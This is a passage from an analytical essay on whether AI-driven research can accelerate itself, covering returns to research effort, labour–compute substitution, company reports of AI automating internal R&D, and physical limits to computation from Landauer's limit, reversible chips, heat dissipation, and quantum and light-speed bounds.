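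The chip industry is a good test of this objection because its ideas clearly got harder to find. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so, which makes r about 5. Ideas per researcher fell steeply, but if the industry's own output could have supplied its researchers, their number would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

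With a fixed number of researchers, progress would slow down, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this holds in industries from farming to semiconductors. AI changes the outcome only because it adds to the research effort as it improves. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how to measure AI improvement, argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, because writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and reuse one another's results.

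Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long the acceleration would last. The historical estimates of r are averages over one or a few decades of human research. For an intelligence explosion, r would have to stay above 1 across many orders of magnitude, on problems no one has yet tried to solve. Even in Davidson and Houlden's model, acceleration that starts with an r of 1.2 ends early.

### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

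AI research needs experiments, which run on chips. If AI gave a lab a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips, the speed-up would depend on how well labour can substitute for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, the two are useful only in a fixed proportion, like drivers and lorries, so extra labour adds nothing. At higher values, researchers can compensate for a lack of chips, for example by designing better experiments.

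The next table shows a lab's research output as a multiple of its starting level, assuming that labour and computing start out equally important and that computing stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | about 30 | about 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding AI researchers could never more than double the lab's output, so returns to further labour would fall towards zero and the software loop would stall. At an elasticity of 1, each hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by ten, however large the lab already is. Davidson and Houlden assume the elasticity is exactly 1 and acknowledge that this assumption is important.

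Nobody knows the true value. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how labs' use of staff and chips responded to changes in their relative price, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Other evidence is indirect. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training outside the final runs for its products, which shows that experiments are valuable to a lab. In interviews for a separate forecast, cited by Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers guessed that they would work about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computing. That would make chips a fairly mild constraint, but the researchers were judging a human lab with fewer chips, and chips could constrain a lab with hundreds of times as much labour much more.

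Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on scaffolding and prompting, which need little computing power.

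These replies are weaker if the most valuable discoveries appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms for the main stage of training have raised efficiency about 2.5 times a year in the largest models, but only 1.5 times a year in small ones. In the extreme case, an improved algorithm would be useless until the lab had enough chips to use it, and a lab that stopped buying chips would soon stop improving its AI. But the pattern may instead have arisen because researchers expected to have more chips and so looked for methods that suit large models. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods and find them.

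A lab could directly test how well labour and computing substitute for each other by randomly varying how much of each its teams get. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest two cheaper alternatives: using AI labour in the experiment, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Data, physical experiments and the parts AI cannot speed up

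Better models also need better data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, the effect on the loop depends on the kind of data. Filtering the text on which a model first trains seems to be a one-time gain. Later training relies increasingly on practice tasks with checkable answers, and AI systems could help design more of these. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho and colleagues, who find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. In that case, a shortage of data may never become the main constraint.

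Anders Sandberg once listed factors that could limit an intelligence explosion, including economic growth, investment, the slow collection of empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable* (2012). They dismissed the economic factors, arguing that any country or company that saw a human-level AI would pay to develop it further. They also thought complexity would not stop a system whose human designers understood it, since an AI with the same skills could understand it too.

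Loosemore and Goertzel were less certain about experiments. Some physical processes take a fixed time, however many are run in parallel. But an experiment may be slow only because nobody has thought of a quicker one. For example, a chip researcher might wait for a silicon crystal to grow when a series of tiny, fast tests could give the same information. They accepted that nobody can know in advance how many experiments are like this. Their argument is strongest for software, where an experiment is a computation that better algorithms can shorten, and weaker for chip production, which depends on factories and materials.

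AI might also speed up only part of the research. Suppose that two processes each account for half of the computation a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that half to almost nothing, overall efficiency no more than doubles. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at, then slows when the remaining parts limit it. AI could also become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, and improve much less at work that needs judgement or taste.

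### A test with data from 2026

Estimates based on image recognition say little about what current AI contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure that contribution with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that labs devote to research. Research effort and efficiency have therefore grown at the same rate, which puts the returns to research at about 1.
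2. Across past models, each extra point on the index has taken about 15 percent more effective compute.
3. The loop can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A smaller gain would not produce enough new efficiency to keep up the pace.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold of 15 percent. Meeting that threshold would have required staff to become about nine times as productive.

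The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. But the benefit of each point seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a past average can understate the benefit of the next point.

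The threshold is just as uncertain. The calculation uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a 2026 estimate in the same paper is that it grows tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold each year while research inputs still triple, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The estimated gain of 9 percent would then be enough for research to accelerate. If research inputs have also been growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold rises again.

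Two of the economists, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They found no overwhelming argument that the acceleration would fizzle out early, and they could not rule out that it would be long and rapid. The calibration is best read as weak evidence that the software loop had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026.

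### What AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, and Raj gives the main results in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude worked at level 4 on 26 percent of the research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

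Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models as judges. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. If the models overrated Claude's contribution, that could inflate the result, but a constant bias is unlikely to explain all of the large rise since February.

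The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If 26 percent of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a case at Anthropic, where Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

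According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. This estimate of the overall effect is also a self-assessment, and it is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain in productivity unless much of that gain is lost to waiting for reviews, experiments and training runs.

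Other measurements suggest that AI is taking on harder parts of research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20 percent of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly mastered it 15 months later. In another Anthropic comparison, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. This matters because the need for human skills such as research judgement could slow an otherwise automated lab.

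OpenAI's figures mostly describe what it puts into research. A company chart discussed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run such agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Researchers would hardly use so much computing if it did not help them. But if OpenAI's algorithms have not started to improve faster as well, these figures point to falling returns.

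The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because the company has not yet seen its growth curves flatten. This is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. The absence of full automation is also weak evidence against a speed-up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it. The review also notes that people find it hard to accurately report their own productivity in surveys.

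*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is too thin to forecast how far AI will automate its own research, and that this evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Much of the missing information is ordinary company data. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how much computing they used to train each model since 2024, how fast their research budgets are growing, and how they divide those budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. With those figures, outsiders could calculate whether research output is growing faster than research input, and repeat the calculation each year to see whether r is rising or falling.

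## How much energy must computing use?

AI systems run on machines that draw power and give off heat, however quickly AI research speeds itself up. Most of this heat comes from the design of today's chips, and better designs could avoid it. But physics sets a minimum amount of heat for any computer that erases information, which limits how much computing it can do with each joule.

### Why erasing a bit produces heat

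A computer stores each bit in a physical object. For example, a particle in a box could represent 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. To erase the bit, the computer must put the particle in the left half, wherever it started. Both starting states then lead to the same final state. But the basic laws of physics never merge two states of a closed system, so the difference must be preserved somewhere else, usually in extra random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this argument in 1961.

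The particle in this box is a gas of one molecule, and erasing the bit compresses that gas from the whole box into half of it. At a constant temperature T, this takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit at 300 kelvin, or 27°C.

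Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) answers several objections to the principle. One is that no states really merge when a computer erases data, because the program and input allow each bit only one value. Bennett replies that the erasing mechanism must work for either value, so at some point it has to remove the barrier between the two halves of the box. The particle then spreads into the whole box without doing any work, and the mechanism must spend energy to squeeze it back.

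Another objection is that Landauer's limit merely restates the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett largely accepts this, but that connection makes the limit harder to escape, because anyone who could erase bits using less energy than the limit could also build a machine that turned the heat of a room into work. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) notes that experiments have also confirmed the limit.

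### From joules per bit to operations per joule

Engineers measure AI computing in floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts Landauer's limit into these units in three steps:

1. At 300 K, one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing for some intermediate results brings the total to about ten erasures.
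3. One joule therefore pays for at most about 3 × 10^19 operations.

Forethought compares this with about 10^13 operations per joule in early 2025, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. However, it does not state the numerical precision of the 2025 figure, and a chip does more operations per joule when each number has fewer bits.

The table compares current hardware with the limit at equal precision. For the hardware, it divides NVIDIA's listed peak speed for a 100-megawatt site filled with Vera Rubin systems by the site's power, which gives operations per joule. For the limit, it scales Forethought's ten erasures in proportion to the length of the numbers.

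| Precision | Vera Rubin site, operations per joule | Landauer's limit, operations per joule | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^19 | 5 million |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 5 million |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 11 million |

At 8 bits the gap is about 6.7 orders of magnitude, so Forethought's estimate holds up well. Other chips give similar results. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement describes a chip that performs just over 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second within 750 watts, which is also about 7 × 10^12 operations per joule. Using estimated power figures, a table in heise's *Microsoft Azure* report implies about 5 × 10^12 for Google's TPU v7 and 4 × 10^12 for Amazon's Trainium 3.

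These are peak speeds, and real workloads spend much of their time waiting for data. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes 10^12 operations per joule in sustained use, which would widen the gap by most of another order of magnitude.

The limit itself is also uncertain, because ten erasures is an optimistic count. It covers little more than the difference between an operation's input and output, while an ordinary circuit also discards information at many internal steps. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that a 4-bit multiplication needs at least 30 transistor switches. If each switch erased one bit, the 4-bit limit would be six times lower than in the table.

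The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Sharma cites estimates that it performs between 10^15 and 10^17 operations per second. At 20 watts, that is between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. The 4-bit row is the fairest comparison because, according to Ho and colleagues, 4 bits is in line with estimates of the brain's precision. On that basis, the brain is between 4 and 360 times as efficient as a Vera Rubin site at peak speed. Landauer's limit would still allow at least 14,000 times the brain's efficiency.

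The range for the brain is wide because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation. The low estimates count only signals that cross synapses, and the high ones add processing inside neurons and slower chemical changes. The comparison also assumes that an operation in a brain is as useful as one in a chip, which nobody has shown.

### Where present chip technology would stop

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, which represents bits as electric charge on transistors and wires. Whenever a bit changes, the circuit loses nearly all the energy stored in that charge. Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI, estimated how efficient CMOS could become by adding up two sources of energy use.

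Switching a transistor takes much more energy than Landauer's limit because a chip has to be reliable. If a transistor held its bit with an energy of only kT ln 2, random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that each switch takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, and that each 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. The figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits, which take up much of a real chip.

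Moving a signal along a wire means charging the wire, and the energy this takes per operation is

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) per metre, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires but hardly change C, which stayed at about the same value from 2007 to 2022. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today. Ho and colleagues think 0.1 volts is the lowest realistic value, because at lower voltages a transistor no longer switches clearly between on and off. With every quantity in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, wires and transistors each cost about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so improving only one of them would at best halve the total.

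Sampling across all the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16 allows a comparison with NVIDIA's H100 chip at 16 bits, because the size of a simple multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

If the baseline is a Vera Rubin site instead, the remaining improvement is about 180-fold at 16 bits and 340-fold at 4 bits, so 200-fold is still a fair summary. The site's 16-bit efficiency, 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, is barely above the 1.4 × 10^12 that Ho and colleagues give for the H100, although the newer figure includes the power use of the whole site. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers brings a much larger gain, making the same site almost nine times as efficient. That source of improvement will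 soon run out, since no number can be shorter than one bit.

The 200-fold estimate could be too high, because it assumes that all wires are as short as those inside an arithmetic circuit. Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from external memory takes about 5. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it once, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching another. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reported that chips were already losing 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them.

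Later estimates differ mainly in what they count. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that progress is already flattening near a CMOS floor of about 0.1 picojoules per operation. That figure can't be a floor for low-precision arithmetic, because a Vera Rubin site already uses about 0.07 picojoules per 4-bit operation.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the minimum for a reliable switch at about 100 kT, or 140 times Landauer's limit, within the range Ho and colleagues used. It adds that neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips built for them could use less energy per switch than reliable logic needs. For technologies beyond digital CMOS, it cites a target of 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules per operation. Even 0.001 picojoules would be only about 70 times better than a Vera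 Rubin site at 4 bits.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Its range extends two standard deviations either side of that estimate, from about 11 to 7,000 times the 4-bit efficiency of a Vera Rubin site.

The efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and a five-million-fold improvement, which would reach Landauer's limit, would take about 60. AI that sped up chip research could shorten both periods, but most of the gains in the longer one would require a replacement for CMOS.

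### Why refrigeration does not beat the limit

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 10 K costs only a thirtieth as much as at 300 K. On a warm planet, however, a refrigerator must pump the heat from the cold computer out to the warm surroundings, and the pumping takes work. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, a proposal to search for the waste heat of alien computers, gives the minimum. To remove heat Q from a computer at temperature T and release it at an outside temperature T_out, an ideal refrigerator needs

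W = Q × (T_out − T) / T.

The total energy needed is the original heat plus this work, Q + W = Q × T_out / T. For one erased bit, Q is kT ln 2, so T cancels and the total is kT_out ln 2, which is Landauer's limit at the outside temperature. At 10 K, for example, the erasure takes about 0.1 × 10^-21 joules and the refrigerator uses another 2.8 × 10^-21, for a total of 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Real refrigerators use more energy than ideal ones. An ideal refrigerator at 4 K would use 74 watts to remove each watt of heat. According to *The resource cost of large scale quantum computing* (2021), the large cooling plant at the physics laboratory CERN reaches about 30 percent of the ideal efficiency, so it needs about 250 watts. Including cooling, a computer operating at Landauer's limit at 4 K would then use more than three times as much energy as one operating at the limit at room temperature.

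Ordinary CMOS would lose far more. *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019) notes that CMOS uses nearly the same energy at any temperature at which it works, and that refrigeration to 4 K multiplies total power consumption by about 1,000.

Cooling can still help a machine that uses far more energy than the limit. Some materials, for example, become superconducting when cold and carry signals without resistance. If this saves more energy than the refrigerator uses, the machine's energy use gets closer to kT_out ln 2 but cannot fall below it.

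A colder environment lowers the limit. Garrett calculates that an object 100 times as far from the sun as Earth settles at about 28 K without refrigeration, so each joule could erase about 11 times as many bits there as at 300 K. The largest possible gain is about 110-fold, because radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps even empty space at 2.7 K.

### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by building whole programs from steps that the computer can undo. Swapping two bits, for example, has no minimum energy requirement, because a second swap restores the original state.

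Most ordinary logic cannot be undone. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible version keeps both inputs and writes the result into a blank third bit.

A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release heat again. Instead, the computer copies the final answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its blank state and leaves only the input and the answer. Bennett explains that a computer can do any deterministic calculation reversibly if it saves a copy of the input, and that this need not take much more time or memory. The computer must still use energy to erase any inputs or answers it later discards, but these may be a tiny share of all the bits it handled.

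A reversible computer can give off very little heat only if it runs slowly. In theory, a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls could run at full speed without losing energy, but Bennett found that the faint gravity of turbulence in nearby stars would ruin the calculation within about a hundred collisions (recounted in Earley 2022, *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*). Any real machine has to correct the errors that heat causes, and Earley proves that the heat from each operation then rises at least in proportion to the machine's speed.

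If a reversible processor runs at half speed, each operation gives off half as much heat, and the processor uses a quarter of the power. Four such processors use as much power as the original and do twice as much work. To do the same work with a tenth of the energy, a company needs ten times as many processors, each running at a tenth of the speed.

Conventional computers face a similar trade-off between speed and energy near Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 per erased bit. According to *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (2021), erasing a bit quickly takes more energy than this, but a machine with a very large number of slow processors could come close to the limit if its task could be fully divided among them.

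Reversible computing saves energy but needs more hardware. In 2023, Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, it would make no economic sense to buy ten times as many chips to save most of the electricity. That would change if chips became much cheaper, or if power or cooling became so scarce that a company could not buy more at any reasonable price.

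### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Working reversible chips must also avoid losing energy to sudden changes in voltage. In an ordinary chip, charge flows across a large voltage difference and its energy turns into heat. In adiabatic circuits, the supply voltage rises and falls gradually, so the difference stays small and the circuit can recover much of the energy and use it in the next operation.

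The London company Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded, has built a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with a power supply that moves energy back and forth like a pendulum. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank of Vaire told the magazine that it was the first chip to include both features, and that either feature alone would recover little energy.

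A 30 percent saving means about 1.4 times as much computing per joule, far less than the 200-fold improvement that may still be possible with CMOS. In May, Kahn (2025) had reported in *Fortune* that the company said early tests of its components suggested a 50 percent saving, but nobody had independently verified this. Vaire's first chip was also far simpler than an AI processor. Earley told eeNews Europe that its logic consisted of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row, and that the company had not optimised it.

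Erik DeBenedictis of the computing company Zettaflops told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone had been before. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because reversible chips are slow. They run cooler, so they can be packed closer together, which makes up for some of the lost speed but raises the cost.

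Work published in 2026 is mostly about design. *RENESIS* (2026) is a software tool that converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible adiabatic one and calculates whether the recovered energy justifies the extra circuitry. The paper suggests that such circuits suit highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, such as the matrix multiplications in neural networks. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes another way to convert existing designs, gate by gate, and predicts that the converted chips will be larger.

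### Getting the heat out

Heat also limits how tightly builders can pack a computer. A machine twice as wide, with the same shape, has eight times the volume but only four times the surface. If processors fill it at the same density and run at the same speed, they produce eight times as much heat, and each square metre of surface must shed twice as much. Any cooling system can carry a limited amount of heat through each square metre, so beyond a certain size the machine must run more slowly, contain empty space or be spread out into a thin sheet.

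Earley calculates how this affects the total speed of a spherical computer of radius r. If each operation gives off a fixed amount of heat, total speed can grow only in proportion to the surface area, or r². A reversible computer can fill its whole volume with slower processors, so its total speed grows in proportion to r^2.5. If the radius grows 100-fold, an irreversible computer becomes 10,000 times as fast and a reversible one 100,000 times as fast, although each of the reversible computer's processors runs at a tenth of its former speed.

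Chip designers already face this problem when they stack memory in layers. According to the magazine Asterisk, heat makes memory lose its data sooner, so the chip has to refresh the data more often, which produces more heat.

A computer in space can lose heat steadily only by radiating it, because there is no surrounding air or water to carry it away. An ideal surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K that is about 460 watts, or 920 for a thin panel that radiates from both sides. A one-gigawatt computer would therefore need about 1.1 square kilometres of panel, ignoring any sunlight that falls on it. More efficient chips would do more computing for the same heat, and so with the same area of panel. At 8-bit precision, the computer could perform about 7 × 10^21 operations per second with the efficiency of a Vera Rubin site and about 3.5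 × 10^28 at Landauer's limit.

A hotter radiator can be smaller. At 350 K, the panel would need only about 0.6 square kilometres, but Landauer's limit would be 17 percent higher than at 300 K. At 30 K, each joule could erase ten times as many bits as at 300 K, but the panel would need 10,000 times the area, or about 11,000 square kilometres. Garrett cites Wright's analysis, which concludes that builders with limited material should put their computers close to a star and run them hot. Garrett replies that a civilisation with plenty of material but limited energy would do better to build large, cold computers.

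## How do quantum mechanics and the speed of light limit a computer?

Reversible computers can avoid most of the energy use of ordinary computing, but they still have a maximum speed. Quantum mechanics limits how many times a second a machine with a given amount of energy can change its state, and the speed of light limits how quickly one part of the machine can affect another.

### The speed and memory of one kilogram

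Physicists have derived three bounds that apply to computers of any design. In the table, E is the computer's energy (at most mc² for a mass m), R is its radius, h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), and ħ is h/2π.

| Bound | Formula | Value for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | E/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second |
| Margolus–Levitin bound | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second |
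| Bekenstein bound | 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 bits in a one-litre sphere |

Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed the first of these limits in the 1960s. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, which links short times to large spreads of energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, reports several criticisms of the derivation, including that it misreads the uncertainty principle.

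Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, which a bit has to do to perform an operation. E is measured from the lowest energy the system can have, as Lloyd specifies in *Computational capacity of the universe*. Adding up the rates of all the parts gives a maximum of 4E/h operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more parts does not raise the total, because a million parts with a millionth of the energy each would run a millionth as fast.

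This bound depends on the energy a machine contains, whether or not that energy turns into heat, so it also applies to reversible computers. It applies to quantum computers too, which can solve some problems in far fewer steps but still need at least the minimum time for each step.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a computer can store. Because of quantum uncertainty, an isolated region of finite size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states, so it can store only a finite number of bits. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) gives the bound as 2.577 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius. The figure in the table applies this bound to a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres.

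Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could hold only 2.13 × 10^31 bits if all its energy became radiation. Other kinds of particle would add little. A black hole does reach the Bekenstein bound, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it can hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

### Why nobody could build this machine

Almost all the energy in a kilogram of matter is in the form of mass and does no computing. To run at full speed, Lloyd's machine would have to convert all its matter into radiation at almost 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares this radiation to a thermonuclear explosion, and the builders would have to control every particle in it.

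Errors also limit a computer, because it must remove the information they generate through its surface. Lloyd calculates that his machine could handle at most one error in every ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, about the total output of the Sun.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each bit changed 10^15 times a second, the machine would perform 10^40 operations per second. Sandberg notes that at faster rates, the energy involved would exceed that of chemical bonds and the material would start to break up. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would release about 3 × 10^19 watts of heat under Landauer's limit, more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It would vaporise itself unless nearly all its operations were reversible.

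Lloyd points out that experimental quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the Margolus–Levitin bound permits, given the tiny energy of the interaction that flips them. Under the same bound, a transistor that switches with 3 × 10^-20 joules, the lowest figure in Ho and colleagues' range, could in principle switch about 2 × 10^14 times a second. Ordinary processors run at only a few billion cycles a second because heat and circuit design limit them long before quantum mechanics does.

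Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites physical limits of this kind as one reason why self-improvement cannot continue forever. He gives no numbers, and the argument has less practical force because the limits are so far away. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip performs 5 × 10^15 operations per second. Even if each operation counts as a thousand elementary steps, a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit would be about 10^32 times as fast. The bounds set a ceiling, but growth will almost certainly meet other obstacles first.

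### How much a chip can do while a signal travels

In Lloyd's one-litre machine, each bit could change about ten billion times while light crossed from one side to the other, so the parts would have to do most of their computing without receiving signals from one another. Ordinary computers have the same communication delay problem when they are large enough.

The table gives the shortest possible delay over three distances, and how many one-nanosecond clock cycles and Maia 200 operations fit into each delay.

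| Path | Delay at light speed | Clock cycles | 8-bit operations by one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the far side of the Earth, along the surface | 67 milliseconds | 67 million | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Across a machine the size of Jupiter | 0.48 seconds | 480 million | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| Across the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 1 trillion | 5 × 10^18 |

Real networks are slower because light in optical fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in empty space and every connection along the way adds a fixed delay, as Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Fibre alone would raise the first figure to about 100 milliseconds. A question and its answer take twice as long as a single message.

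A machine the size of Jupiter would also need a very low density. Sandberg calculates that gravity would crush the centre of a solid diamond ball with a radius of more than about 9,760 kilometres. The maximum radius is inversely proportional to density, so a Jupiter-sized machine of similar strength would need an average density less than half that of water, unless it were supported in some other way.

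### Why a large mind must slow down or divide

Sandberg measures the effect of delay with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step).

When S is about 1, a signal can cross the system in the time one part takes to complete a step. The human brain is close to this value, since it is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at up to about 100 metres per second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond. When S is much larger, each part completes many steps before a signal from a distant part can reach it.

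The human brain as a whole acts over a few hundred milliseconds. Sandberg estimates that a software mind with light-speed signals could match that pace only if it were no more than about 30,000 kilometres across. The maximum size shrinks as the mind speeds up, to about 30 kilometres for a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human and about 30 metres for one that thinks a million times as fast.

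In his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth, could synchronise all its parts at most 25 times a second. A Jupiter-sized computer could do so about twice a second, and a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit once every 17 minutes. These rates would halve if each synchronisation required a reply.

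Faster parts don't raise these rates, but they let a small region do more computing. A component cannot work as a unit if it switches faster than light can cross it. A component half as wide can switch twice as fast, and eight times as many fit into the same space, so the maximum amount of computing per litre rises 16-fold if designers can remove the heat.

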